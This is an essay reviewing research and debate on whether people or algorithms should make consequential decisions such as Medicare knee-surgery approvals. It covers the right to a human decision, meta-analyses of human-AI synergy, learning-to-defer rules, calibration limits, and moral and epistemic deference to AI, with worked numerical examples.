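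*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would be added to the general rules for AI systems that most American proposals focus on. It differs from a right to have a person decide, because software could make the initial decision if the claimant could learn the reasons for it, respond to them and reach someone with the power to change the result.

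A referee who merely signs the recommendation provides none of this. She cannot explain a recommendation she has not checked, and her name on the ruling suggests that a person has already considered the claimant's side. But she would meet the requirement in Danaher's argument if she had no part in the original ruling and heard the claimant's objections afterwards, with time to read the file and authority to reverse the result.

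### A right to a human decision

The law already reflects some of these concerns, as in Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may not treat an algorithm's risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

Huq doubts that anything justifies a general right to a human decision. Because people already choose the data and goals of most algorithms, he thinks the right must mean human judgement after the software has classified a particular person. He argues that accuracy doesn't support this right, because machines generally make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He is also not persuaded that people have a right to take part in person, since American defendants normally take part through a lawyer and the law mainly protects their freedom to choose one. He shares the fear that algorithms will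 give governments and large companies too much power, but he doubts that scattered individuals could use the right to resist them, since decades of procedural rights have done little to weaken prosecutors.

His doubts matter most to the people a worse human decision would harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to dig, and crews found far fewer bad pipes. Suppose crews can dig at 100 homes a week and would find 70 bad pipes with the tool but 20 without it. Dropping the tool would then leave 50 more households a week waiting for safe pipes. Choosing where to dig doesn't call for mercy, and a missed pipe is just as dangerous when a person missed it. The residents may have had good reason to distrust the city, but a published map and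 an independent check of the tool would have addressed that while leaving far fewer bad pipes in the ground.

Another of Huq's examples, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, seems to favour human decisions. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A system can be more accurate than people overall and still make mistakes like this. The person helped Taylor by investigating, and an official who only signed off on the system's answer would have left the refusal in place.

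Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq would keep machines away from decisions with a moral component, which he thinks they cannot make now or in the foreseeable future, and he recognises that this excludes much of what courts do. His argument concerns predictions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data. Tasioulas accepts that some decisions, such as when to change a traffic light, can be left to machines. He thinks the right to a human decision has most force when a decision is serious and requires someone to balance different values. They disagree most clearly over decisions like bail, which Huq treats largely as a prediction. Tasioulas objects that a judge also has to weigh the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants.

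Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The system making it would have to meet the industry's standards and not rely on flawed training data. *A Right to a Better Decision*, another legal scholar's article in The Regulatory Review, summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq adds that machines can sometimes protect people's dignity. Someone claiming welfare may find it less humiliating to enter her income on a screen than to explain her poverty to a stranger. This is a fair challenge to Tasioulas, because a fellow human being can look down on a claimant as well as sympathise with her.

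Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding from people's bad decisions that machines should replace or assist them. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their warning is a good reason to check what a measure of accuracy leaves out, but it does not show that a person would take those considerations into account in the five minutes Nevada allows her.

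In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a conclusion about Article 22 close to Huq's. He argues that the right has failed on all of its justifications, from accuracy to dignity. But he still wants the law to protect human agency, through human involvement before, after and above the loop as well as within it. For the home-care algorithm, this could mean letting older people help decide what the formula counts, and giving them someone to complain to when it goes wrong.

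The harm that a right to a human decision can cause depends a good deal on its form. Tasioulas distinguishes a duty to let people opt out of an automated decision, a duty to let them appeal to a person, and a ban on automating the decision. Suppose again that clinicians wrongly refuse 60 of 1,000 sound requests for knee surgery and that software wrongly refuses 40. A ban imposes 20 extra wrongful refusals on patients who may not care who decides. With an opt-out, only patients who choose a clinician take the higher risk. With an appeal, the software decides first and a clinician reviews its refusals. If she corrects half of the 40 mistakes, 20 remain, though she may also approve some operations that the software was right to refuse.

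The case for letting people opt out is weaker when somebody else bears the risk. A defendant who expects the algorithm to rate him as dangerous will ask for a human judge, and if the judge wrongly releases him, his next victim suffers for that choice. Even without an opt-out, he could still be entitled to a hearing and an explanation.

### Which moral roles people accept

Public opinion about machines in moral roles depends on what the machine has to do. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from making sure that a company follows rules somebody else has set. In four of the paper's five experiments, participants read about a company that used either an AI or a human executive to check that it behaved ethically, for example by avoiding forced labour. They also read that the company or its executives stood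 to gain money from relaxing the rules. Participants rated the company on seven-point scales, mostly for how willing they would be to buy from it.

| Experiment | People analysed | AI checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Shoes, no further information | 601 in both shoe conditions | 4.85 | 4.53 |
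| Shoes, checker had put profit before ethics | 601 in both shoe conditions | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The milk and T-shirt figures come from one experiment with Australian students, and the last two rows come from another with people recruited online. The bank's score also includes how appropriate participants found the checker's actions.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people prefer the AI because it has no ulterior motives. In the bank experiment, participants suspected the AI of such motives less than they suspected the executive (3.02 versus 4.36). To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants in the next experiment that the checker, whether AI or human, had previously put profit before ethics. If motives explained the preference, this should have removed it. Ratings fell sharply for both, but the gap between them hardly changed. Participants still suspected the human more,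 which the researchers attribute to a deep-seated belief that people are more self-interested. Something else about the AI may also have appealed to them.

In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 for the person to 100 for the AI. The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.47 when it was to decide what the rules should be. On average, people therefore favoured the human in both roles, though only slightly in the first. When asked why, 35 per cent of those considering the first role mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those considering the second. More than half of the second group said that moral decisions need a human being, for instance because they are emotional or complex.

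These attitudes are useful to a company selling shoes, but they cannot show who ought to decide. The participants were customers imagining somebody else's workplace, and no machine was judging them. They could also be mistaken about the facts. Software may have no financial motive, but a Medicare contractor that profits from refusals does, and it can set the software's threshold accordingly. Even well-informed approval would not be enough, because most people could be content with a procedure that wrongs a few. The preferences of the person being judged, as with Dhami's offenders, do have some moral weight, since a claimant can waive a protection that exists for her own benefit, but shoppers who are happy with the software cannot waive it for her.

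## Whether people and machines decide better together

A patient who would accept a machine's decision about her knee might still want a clinician to check it, hoping that two deciders will catch more mistakes than one. Researchers call it augmentation when clinicians decide better with software than without it, and synergy when clinicians with software also do better than the software alone. Augmentation is enough to justify buying the software if a hospital means to keep its clinicians anyway. If the hospital keeps them in the process for the sake of accuracy, it needs synergy, because otherwise patients would get more accurate decisions from whichever of the two does better alone.

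### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. The papers measured performance in marks, minutes, error rates and other units, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for exaggerated differences in small samples. Suppose doctors working alone average 70 marks on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If g is 0.5, doctors with AI average about 75.

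People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI working alone. In those experiments, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). On the doctors' test, if the AI alone averaged 80, doctors using it would average about 76.5. Most of the other experiments could not have revealed such a loss, because nobody measured how well the AI did alone.

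The same three researchers had reached a similar result two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older, non-generative systems, and found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that this was "our most surprising finding", since many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the two reviews cover different kinds of AI and almost entirely different experiments.

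Both averages hide large differences between experiments. In the 2024 review, teams did worse than their better member alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It mattered more which member was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

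Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

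In the newer review, teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation. Neither feature had made a significant difference in the 2024 review. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. These results are therefore better treated as ideas for new experiments than as advice.

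### How far to trust an automated review

AI agents carried out most of the 2026 review. They followed citations to 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers by title and abstract, read them, and extracted the numbers from the 420 they kept. The system repeats this process as new studies appear, so the results here, from its run of 26 October 2026, will change.

An agent that misreads an experiment's design can distort the average without anyone noticing. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but if one paper in ten contained a wrong number, a check of 30 papers would still have about a 4 per cent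 chance of finding none. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check, and warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

Other weaknesses would remain even if people had done all the reading. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find no effect. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces the loss relative to the better member, whether person or AI, to −0.20. Comparing the pair with its better member is also a demanding standard. Researchers measure each member's performance with some error, so the higher score tends to be a slight overestimate. A hospital choosing between a person and an AI also does not know in advance which will do better.

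### Why a good reviewer can make the software worse

Suppose a reviewer working alone decides 800 of 1,000 requests for knee surgery correctly, and software decides 900 correctly. If their errors are independent, the cases divide as follows:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer wrong | 180 | 20 |

A team that settled every disagreement correctly would get 980 cases right. To come close, the reviewer would have to distinguish the 80 disagreements in which she is right from the 180 in which the software is right, and the cases aren't labelled that way. Suppose she rightly overrides the software in 40 cases and wrongly overrides it in 60. The team then gets 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 cases right. That is 80 more than she gets alone, so the software would look like a success in a study comparing her work with and without it. But patients would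 have received 20 more correct decisions from the software alone. With 40 right overrides, synergy requires fewer than 40 wrong ones.

Her judgement in this example is not poor. She sticks to her answer in half the cases where she alone is right and in only a third of those where she alone is wrong, so she can tell the difference to some extent. The trouble is that when the two disagree, the software is right more than twice as often. To do better than the software, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to stick to her answer when it is right as when it is wrong. If their errors are independent, this threshold is the software's odds of being right divided by hers:

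(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.8 / 0.2) = 9 / 4 = 2.25

The same calculation applies when the person is more accurate than the software. If she were right in 900 cases and the software in 800, the pair would outperform her alone only if she were more than 2.25 times as likely to adopt its answer when it alone was right as when she alone was right. The accuracy figures alone therefore do not explain why teams do better when the person is the stronger member. One possible explanation is that people mostly keep their own answers, which does much more harm when the software is the stronger member.

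### Right and wrong corrections

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into general conditions. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, the team gives the answer they share. Synergy then requires two things, and is guaranteed if both hold:

- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right.
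- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the machine against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

The reviewer's team meets the second condition because she gives up 120 wrong answers and only 40 right ones. It fails the first because she makes 60 wrong overrides and only 40 right ones. When the machine is more accurate than the human, meeting the first condition guarantees synergy. To meet it, the reviewer must find real exceptions, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, more often than she imagines them.

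These conditions follow from counting cases, so they cannot explain how to make a reviewer better at choosing. They do show that a hospital needs to record the answer the reviewer gives before seeing the software's, the software's answer, the final decision and, once it is known, the right answer.

Campagner and colleagues had such records from seven medical studies, in which clinicians gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In the table, an override is a case where a clinician kept a first answer that conflicted with the AI's.

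| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
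| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Augmentation appeared in all seven studies, but synergy appeared only in the last three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, so the team loses what those people could have contributed.

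Their own counts suggest instead that the main problem in the four studies without synergy was that clinicians ignored good advice. Clinicians in those studies who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, so the AI had not discouraged them much. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their answer 59 to 84 per cent of the time. In the colorectal study, endoscopists gave up more than a third of the answers that they alone had right, but still achieved synergy because they also gave up more than three-quarters of those they alone had wrong.

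The studies' design may have contributed to this, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Five of the seven also used a simulated AI, which clinicians could not get to know in ordinary work. The largest gain came from the smallest study, in which seven orthopaedists read 12 X-rays. They sometimes changed their answer even when the AI had agreed with it, which corrected 10 mistakes but made 16 right answers wrong. There was still synergy because they gained far more from the cases where they and the AI disagreed than they lost in this way.

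### Ignoring good advice

Psychologists noticed long before generative AI that people are reluctant to use good formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. This habit leads to worse decisions when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

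Aversion to algorithms is not universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. A hospital should therefore not assume that expertise makes its staff better at using advice.

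*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ignoring a machine and misusing it. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan. In part of the experiment, the radiologists assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

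The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet on average their diagnoses improved only when they saw the clinical history, not when they saw the AI's estimates. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not manage to combine it with the AI's estimates.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. With its help, they did better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was unsure. They also did better with it when they were uncertain themselves, and worse when they were confident. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated its estimate as separate evidence even though both estimates drew on the same X-ray.

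Of the two mistakes, only counting the same evidence twice can explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' judgements worse. A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still gets some of its benefit, but one who double-counts evidence may be less accurate than she would have been without the advice.

The researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. A radiologist who noticed something all five had missed would have scored lower for it. The AI also dates from 2019, and a better one might give better advice, but that would not stop radiologists from counting evidence twice.

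### Two opinions based on the same evidence

Suppose a radiologist starts out thinking that pneumonia is as likely as not. A shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate to 70 per cent, and then the AI also reports 70 per cent. She cannot tell from that figure whether the AI relied on the same shadow or on different evidence. She should stay at 70 per cent if it relied on the same shadow, but raise her estimate to about 84 per cent if it relied on different evidence.

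Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when people always treat the machine's evidence as new. Their model measures how good a person's or a machine's information is by its precision, which is higher when errors are smaller. It also includes an overlap, λ, which is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The average squared error of a person who uses the machine's advice is then

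1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

and τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's evidence and of the machine's. The first term is the error she would make if none of the evidence overlapped. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

If a person already knows less than half of the machine's evidence, its advice always improves her decisions. If she knows more than half, advice from a weak machine makes her decisions worse, because it mostly repeats what she knows and she counts that evidence twice.

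Suppose the prior knowledge and the person's evidence are equally precise. With an overlap of 20 per cent, the person and the machine together do better than either alone until the machine's evidence is about 3.1 times as precise as hers. With an overlap of 60 per cent, they do better together only while the machine's evidence is between 0.4 and 1.2 times as precise as hers. With an overlap of 80 per cent, they never do better together, so the hospital should use whichever of the two is better alone.

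The model is highly simplified. It assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable she and the machine are, whereas the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. Nobody has yet used it to measure the overlap in a hospital. But it explains how a more accurate machine can give less useful advice if the improvement comes from learning what its users already know.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's and language models' predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that both tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

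Shared errors make the knee reviewer's task harder. Suppose she is also wrong in 50 of the 100 cases the software gets wrong, instead of 20. She alone is then right in 50 cases, and the software alone in 150. The best possible team gets 950 cases right instead of 980. For the team to beat the software, she must be more than three times as likely to keep her answer when she is right as when she is wrong, in the cases where they disagree.

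Byun and Wilder add that people often do not know how good a machine is at a given task. Someone who knew exactly how her errors and the machine's were related could benefit from any new information it had, but someone who doesn't know, and wants to be sure of doing no worse than she would alone, can make much less use of it. If their errors go in the same direction, the machine must be good enough, and she must be bad enough, to outweigh the overlap. Updates make this harder because the relationship between a model's errors and its users' errors may change with each version.

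### Letting the machine choose who decides

If people struggle to combine a machine's advice with what they know, a designer can have either the person or the machine decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to assign patients based on the AI's estimates. They found that most patients should go either to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, but that number would be much larger if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly.

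Computer scientists call one way of arranging this learning to defer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed an early version in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In its simplest form, the machine passes on a case if

P(person is right | x) > P(machine is right | x)

where x is everything the machine knows about the case. If a person's time is expensive, the designer can subtract a cost from the left-hand side, so that the machine passes on only cases where the person is better by a worthwhile margin. To estimate the left-hand side, engineers need past cases in which they know the facts, what a person decided and what the right answer was.

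The machine should pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to get it right, which is different from passing on every case the machine finds difficult. If radiologists can't read a blurred scan either, sending it to them achieves nothing. And if the machine is right 85 per cent of the time on some group of patients and specialists are right 95 per cent of the time, it should pass those patients on even though it is fairly confident.

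Deferral can produce synergy without the software or the reviewer overriding the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 knee requests are routine, and the software gets 95 per cent of these right while the reviewer gets 85 per cent right. The other 100 come from remote areas, where the software gets 60 per cent right and the reviewer 80 per cent. The software alone would decide 915 cases correctly, and the reviewer alone 845. If the software decides the routine requests and passes the remote ones to the reviewer, together they decide 935 correctly.

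One of the rule's weak points is missing data, which also made it hard to compare the bail algorithm with judges. A hospital seldom learns whether a patient it refused would have benefited from surgery, so it is hard to train the machine to estimate how well people decide which patients to refuse.

The person may also change. An estimate based on last year's reviewers may not fit this year's, and a reviewer used to seeing all kinds of requests may perform differently when she sees only unusual ones. If the software passes on more than she can handle, her accuracy will probably fall just when the system depends on it. A designer could update the estimates, but that requires a steady supply of cases that both the reviewer and the software decide.

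The machine also compares the two using only the data it has. If the file does not record how far the patient who "declined" physiotherapy lives from a clinic, the software has no basis for passing her case to a reviewer, who could have phoned her to find out.

Finally, deferral uses only one opinion on each case, which wastes information when the person and the machine have different evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, she has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease, which is too low to justify treatment. If both flag her, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 per cent.

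### Why confidence is not enough

The simple rule of following whichever is surer, the person or the machine, can produce less accurate decisions than either would make alone. This can happen even when both are calibrated, meaning that when they say 90 per cent they are right nine times in ten. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate of the two must in effect always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain.

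A small example shows how following the surer party can fail. A reviewer and some software each estimate the chance that a request meets Medicare's criteria:

| Requests | Reviewer's estimate | Software's estimate | Requests that meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

The reviewer and the software are both calibrated. Of the 100 requests that the reviewer rates at 90 per cent, 90 meet the criteria, and of the 50 she rates at 20 per cent, 10 do. The same is true of the software's ratings. Each alone would decide 130 of the 150 requests correctly. But a 20 per cent rating amounts to only 80 per cent confidence that a request fails the criteria, so when the two disagree, the 90 per cent rating is the more confident one. Following it gives the wrong answer in all 20 disagreements, and the team decides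 only 120 requests correctly.

Following the less sure party would give 140, better than either alone. The estimates don't show this, so someone would have to check how past disagreements turned out, and the pattern might be reversed in another hospital. A hospital needs to know how often each party is right given what the other thinks, but confidence indicates only how often each is right in general.

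Synergy is still possible under the theorem, which covers only rules that use the two estimates alone, with no record of how they relate to each other and to the right answers. Learning to defer falls outside the theorem because it uses such records, so it cannot easily do without them. A committee can also avoid the theorem's limit if its members' errors are independent, but a hospital cannot assume independence when its doctors and its software read the same X-rays.

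Peng and colleagues suggest designing systems around this exception. One party makes all the decisions, and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. For example, a reviewer would override the software if the file concerned the wrong knee, but not if she had a hunch about the surgeon. This works only if she is never wrong when she feels certain, which is a demanding condition. Even if she doesn't meet it, the rule would still remove many of the doubtful overrides that reduced the number of correct decisions from 900 to 880.

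### Chess and the future of synergy

Chess players have had longer than doctors to find out whether partnerships with machines last. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, played a match the following year in which both players could consult computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he described a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, where teams of both beat even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won against opponents who included grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the computers' analysis, which he considered more important than skill at chess.

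This was synergy, and it encouraged the hope that people with machines would always beat machines alone. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the international federation lets them use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. These results cannot show how much people still contribute, because a player can draw by improving on the program's moves or by copying them. But the contribution is probably rarely large enough to win a game.

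The arithmetic in the knee example supports the same conclusion. If the reviewer stays at 80 per cent while the software improves, she has fewer mistakes to catch and needs to be much better at recognising them.

| Software's accuracy | Cases in 1,000 where only she is right | How many times likelier she must be to keep a right answer than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 40 | 4.75 |
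| 99% | 8 | 24.75 |

Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people do not get better at using them, the machine alone will eventually outperform the person and machine together. In their model, this happens only because people double-count evidence they share with the machine. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would always do at least slightly better than the machine alone, as long as she had evidence it lacked. Better training could therefore extend the period in which people and machines decide better together, though the gain might become too small to justify the cost of employing a person.

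Chess is an unfavourable test for people, because both players and programs can see the whole board and the rules settle who has won. A doctor may have information that no program has. The radiologists' advantage came from clinical histories, which the AI lacked because privacy rules and practical obstacles made them hard to obtain for training. That advantage would shrink if developers overcame those obstacles. A hospital that connects its software to patients' histories should therefore retest the software on its own, even if its doctors previously improved on its results.

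## What deferring to machines does to the people who defer

A doctor who learns that her hospital's software is more accurate than she is has a good reason to adopt its answers, and her patients may do better if she does. But someone who adopts answers every day may stop checking them and eventually lose the ability to check them. How much this matters depends partly on how much weight she should give the software's answers, which philosophers dispute.

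### When deference is rational

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended the pre-emption view for human experts. According to this view, a person who recognises a better authority on some question should let its answer replace her own reasons. Supporters argue that if the authority has a better track record than she does, any compromise between its answer and hers moves her away from the more reliable source.

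Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains why this view looks especially attractive for AI and then rejects it. A system may not have taken into account something its user knows, and its excellent record may lead her to assume that it did. It often gives no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict also has a conclusion but no grounds for it. The last two objections fit image classifiers better than language models, which can express doubt and offer reasons, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

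Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the machine's answer is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He thinks a user should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless:

- the question is outside the field in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
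- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider

The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku propose a third approach, "epistemic heed", for a future in which machines surpass people at all reasoning. A person should still work out her own answer as far as she can. She should then learn the machine's answer and reasoning, compare them with her own, and lean towards the machine where it is clearly superior.

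Suppose Medicare's software recommends refusing a knee operation, and nine in ten of its refusals are right. The reviewer knows that the patient, recorded as declining physiotherapy, lives three hours from a clinic, a fact missing from the file. On a strict pre-emption view, she should refuse anyway. On the total-evidence view, she should ask how strongly the distance suggests that the refusal is wrong. If living that far away is 18 times as common among patients the software wrongly refuses as among those it rightly refuses, the odds that this refusal is right fall from 9:1 to 1:2, and she should approve the operation. Epistemic heed leads to the same answer, because comparing her reasons with the software's would show her that it hadn't accounted for the distance.

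Suppose she has only a vague impression that the surgeon is careful, an impression she is twice as likely to have when the software is wrong as when it is right. The odds are still 9 to 2 in favour of refusing, so all three views recommend refusing, but they differ in how much work she must do first. A believer in pre-emption can sign without forming an opinion, Lange's reviewer has to know the case well enough to spot an exception, and Tsai and Ku's reviewer has to work through the whole file.

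The argument from track record is stronger than Lange allows when people are bad at combining evidence, like the radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice. Someone who weighs advice badly may do better by simply adopting it. It is also doubtful that Lange's view keeps experts in practice, as he claims. The user defers unless one of his exceptions applies, so with a good system she will nearly always defer. That gives her little chance to maintain the skill she needs to notice the exceptions.

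Tsai and Ku require reviewers to practise, which they compare to walking for one's health when driving would be quicker. But unlike the walker, who uses only her own time, a reviewer who works through every file for practice also keeps patients waiting.

### Deferring about right and wrong

People who readily defer to a doctor about medicine often feel uneasy about deferring on moral questions. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. She can take a friend's word that animals suffer, and she can assess the friend's arguments. But it seems odd for her to conclude that eating meat is wrong on her friend's word alone.

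*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a puzzle that the philosopher Sarah McGrath drew from this oddity. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, so asking those people what is right should be as normal as asking a geographer about a river. It may seem odd because nobody can tell who the moral experts are. Hills thinks this cannot be the full explanation, because people have just as much reason to doubt their own moral reliability, yet they still feel that they should think the matter through themselves.

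Hills's explanation is that people need moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. She describes this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a lie was wrong can explain it in her own words and work out whether a slightly different lie would be wrong too. Like swimming, these abilities take practice to learn. Understanding also lets people act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but Hills thinks his action lacks moral worth.

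In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines people looking up moral answers the way they look up facts. He accepts that deferring may almost always be right when the alternative is acting wrongly, but he thinks it would still be better to know the answer without deferring. As Hills explains his view, a person who learns from someone else that she should help the needy may feel no inclination to help them, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else she thinks.

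In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose a manager would decide wrongly in three out of ten difficult dismissals, and an adviser in only one. If the manager insists on deciding alone, her employees bear the extra risk. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required and even admirable.

These positions are closer than they look. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow someone else's. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it, and so should believe the women who point it out. A reply to Hills, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), adds that relying on someone's word can be less than ideal without being bad. The manager should therefore defer today if the adviser is better, but she still has reason to want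 to understand the answer.

All of this applies to human advisers too. A wise friend's unexplained verdict gives the manager no more understanding than a machine's, and a language model may explain itself more patiently than the friend. But she has watched her friend live with the results of his choices for years, which is some evidence of his wisdom, and he will have to face her if his advice turns out badly. A model has no such history with her. It is also always available, so she could come to defer to it about everything, whereas a friend would eventually tell her to decide for herself.

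### Following wrong advice

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways people make errors by following a machine. In weak automation bias, a person accepts the machine's answer without checking the available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person sees evidence that the machine is wrong and follows it anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as misplaced trust.

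Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

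Physicians abandoned 23 right answers in 736 decisions, but that rate understates the problem because most of the 736 gave them no chance to be misled. In 48 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of these, or 35 per cent. Much depended on whether they thought at least one of the cited sources supported CORA's answer.

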